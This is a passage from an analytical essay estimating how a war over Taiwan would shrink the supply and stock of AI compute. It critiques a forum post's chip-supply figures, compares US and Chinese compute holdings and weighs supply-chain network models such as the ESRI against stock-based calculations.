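Another forum post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, does give a figure for compute. It assumes that the United States and China would each have only domestic chips, together worth a tenth or less of the old world market. American companies, which had received over 90% of new chips, would then receive the equivalent of 5% to 7.5% of the old total, so their supply of new compute would fall by a factor of 12 to 18. This figure depends entirely on the assumed tenth,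 which the post doesn't derive from a count of plants outside Taiwan. The post also doesn't consider whether anyone could package the wafers those plants make.

The formula for the stock shows what these estimates would mean if they were right. The table assumes growth of 2.5 times a year and that every existing chip keeps working.

| Assumption | Shortfall in compute stock |
|---|---|
| New supply shrinks 12 to 18 times, after one year | 55% to 57% |
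| New supply shrinks 12 to 18 times, after two years | 77% to 79% |
| No new chips at all for 20 months | 78% |

A 12-fold cut and an 18-fold cut lead to almost the same shortfall, since either removes more than nine tenths of deliveries. How long the cut lasts matters far more. The 20-month row probably understates the shortfall, because a competitor that had caught up with TSMC's technology would still have to build enough fabs to replace TSMC's output. Over 15 years, comparison with the old path stops making sense, because growth of 2.5 times a year would multiply the stock almost a millionfold, which is implausible even without a war.

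The same post also assumes that American leaders would give the leading company its rivals' compute, multiplying what it has by 2.5. That equals one year of growth at current rates. A single developer could therefore be on schedule a year after all deliveries had stopped, while the country as a whole had 60% less compute than expected. A large loss would appear in "frontier training compute" if the term meant the total across companies, but not if it meant the largest single run.

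Whether the West would lose more than China is also less clear than *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests. The essay on war timelines points out that China gets many of its chips from Taiwan too, that the United States would have TSMC's Arizona fab and Intel, and that it would almost certainly stop selling chips to China. The United States also has a larger existing stock. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If nobody received new chips, this seven-to-one ratio would persist. It would change only as domestic production on each side became large compared with the existing stock.

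War would also reduce the demand for chips. The Bloomberg Economics analysis in Insurance Journal (2026) allows for a crash in financial markets that depend heavily on optimism about AI. If cloud companies cut their spending sharply in response, some of the missing chips would have gone unsold anyway, so a calculation based only on lost production would overstate the effect of losing the fabs.

### What a network model would add

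An index such as the ESRI would give a much smaller loss for the original example. A plant with 10% of advanced wafers has a replaceability factor of 0.11, so AI designers who buy a tenth of their wafers there would lose about 1.1% of their chips. With the growth term for three months, the compute stock would be 0.2% smaller than otherwise, compared with 2.0% smaller if no other plant has spare capacity.

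For a very large supplier, the error goes the other way because the index doesn't account for time. If TSMC stopped production, the index would show AI designers losing at least 90% of their logic wafers. That may be right for the flow of new chips, but after three months of missing deliveries, the stock of compute would be only about 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Using the index to forecast available compute would therefore overstate the loss fivefold.

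The calculation can't identify which plants would stop together. It starts from *L*, the share of an input that is lost, which the forecaster has to supply. A forecaster might treat the three memory makers as separate risks, with the loss of SK Hynix's half of the market as the worst case. But if all three bought an essential chemical from the same small company, the worst case would be the loss of all high-bandwidth memory. A network model with good product data could trace that dependence before an accident, but one that contains perhaps a third of the real supply links could just as easily miss it.

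A network model could also include more inputs. The minimum over logic, memory and packaging covers only the inputs to a finished AI chip, but a data centre needs complete racks, with servers, networking, optics and cooling. Several of these parts depend on the same fabs as the processors. According to Chiam and colleagues, Nvidia's Rubin systems use 3-nanometre processes for the main processor, the Vera CPU, the chips that connect them and the signal processors in the optical links. A designer that secured all its processor wafers after an accident could still be unable to ship a rack because it lacked switches.

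Some indirect effects would increase the supply of AI chips, and the usual network models get these wrong. In early 2026, high memory prices were making phones more expensive. Phone makers had placed orders expecting sales to grow slightly, but Chiam and colleagues saw signs of a fall of more than 10%. Cancelled phone orders free 3-nanometre wafers. The ESRI would count the cancellations as lost sales for TSMC and pass the loss on to TSMC's suppliers. But in a sold-out market, TSMC can sell the same capacity to an AI chip designer. The designer still needs memory to turn those wafers into AI chips, and the shortage that freed the wafers also makes memory hard to get.
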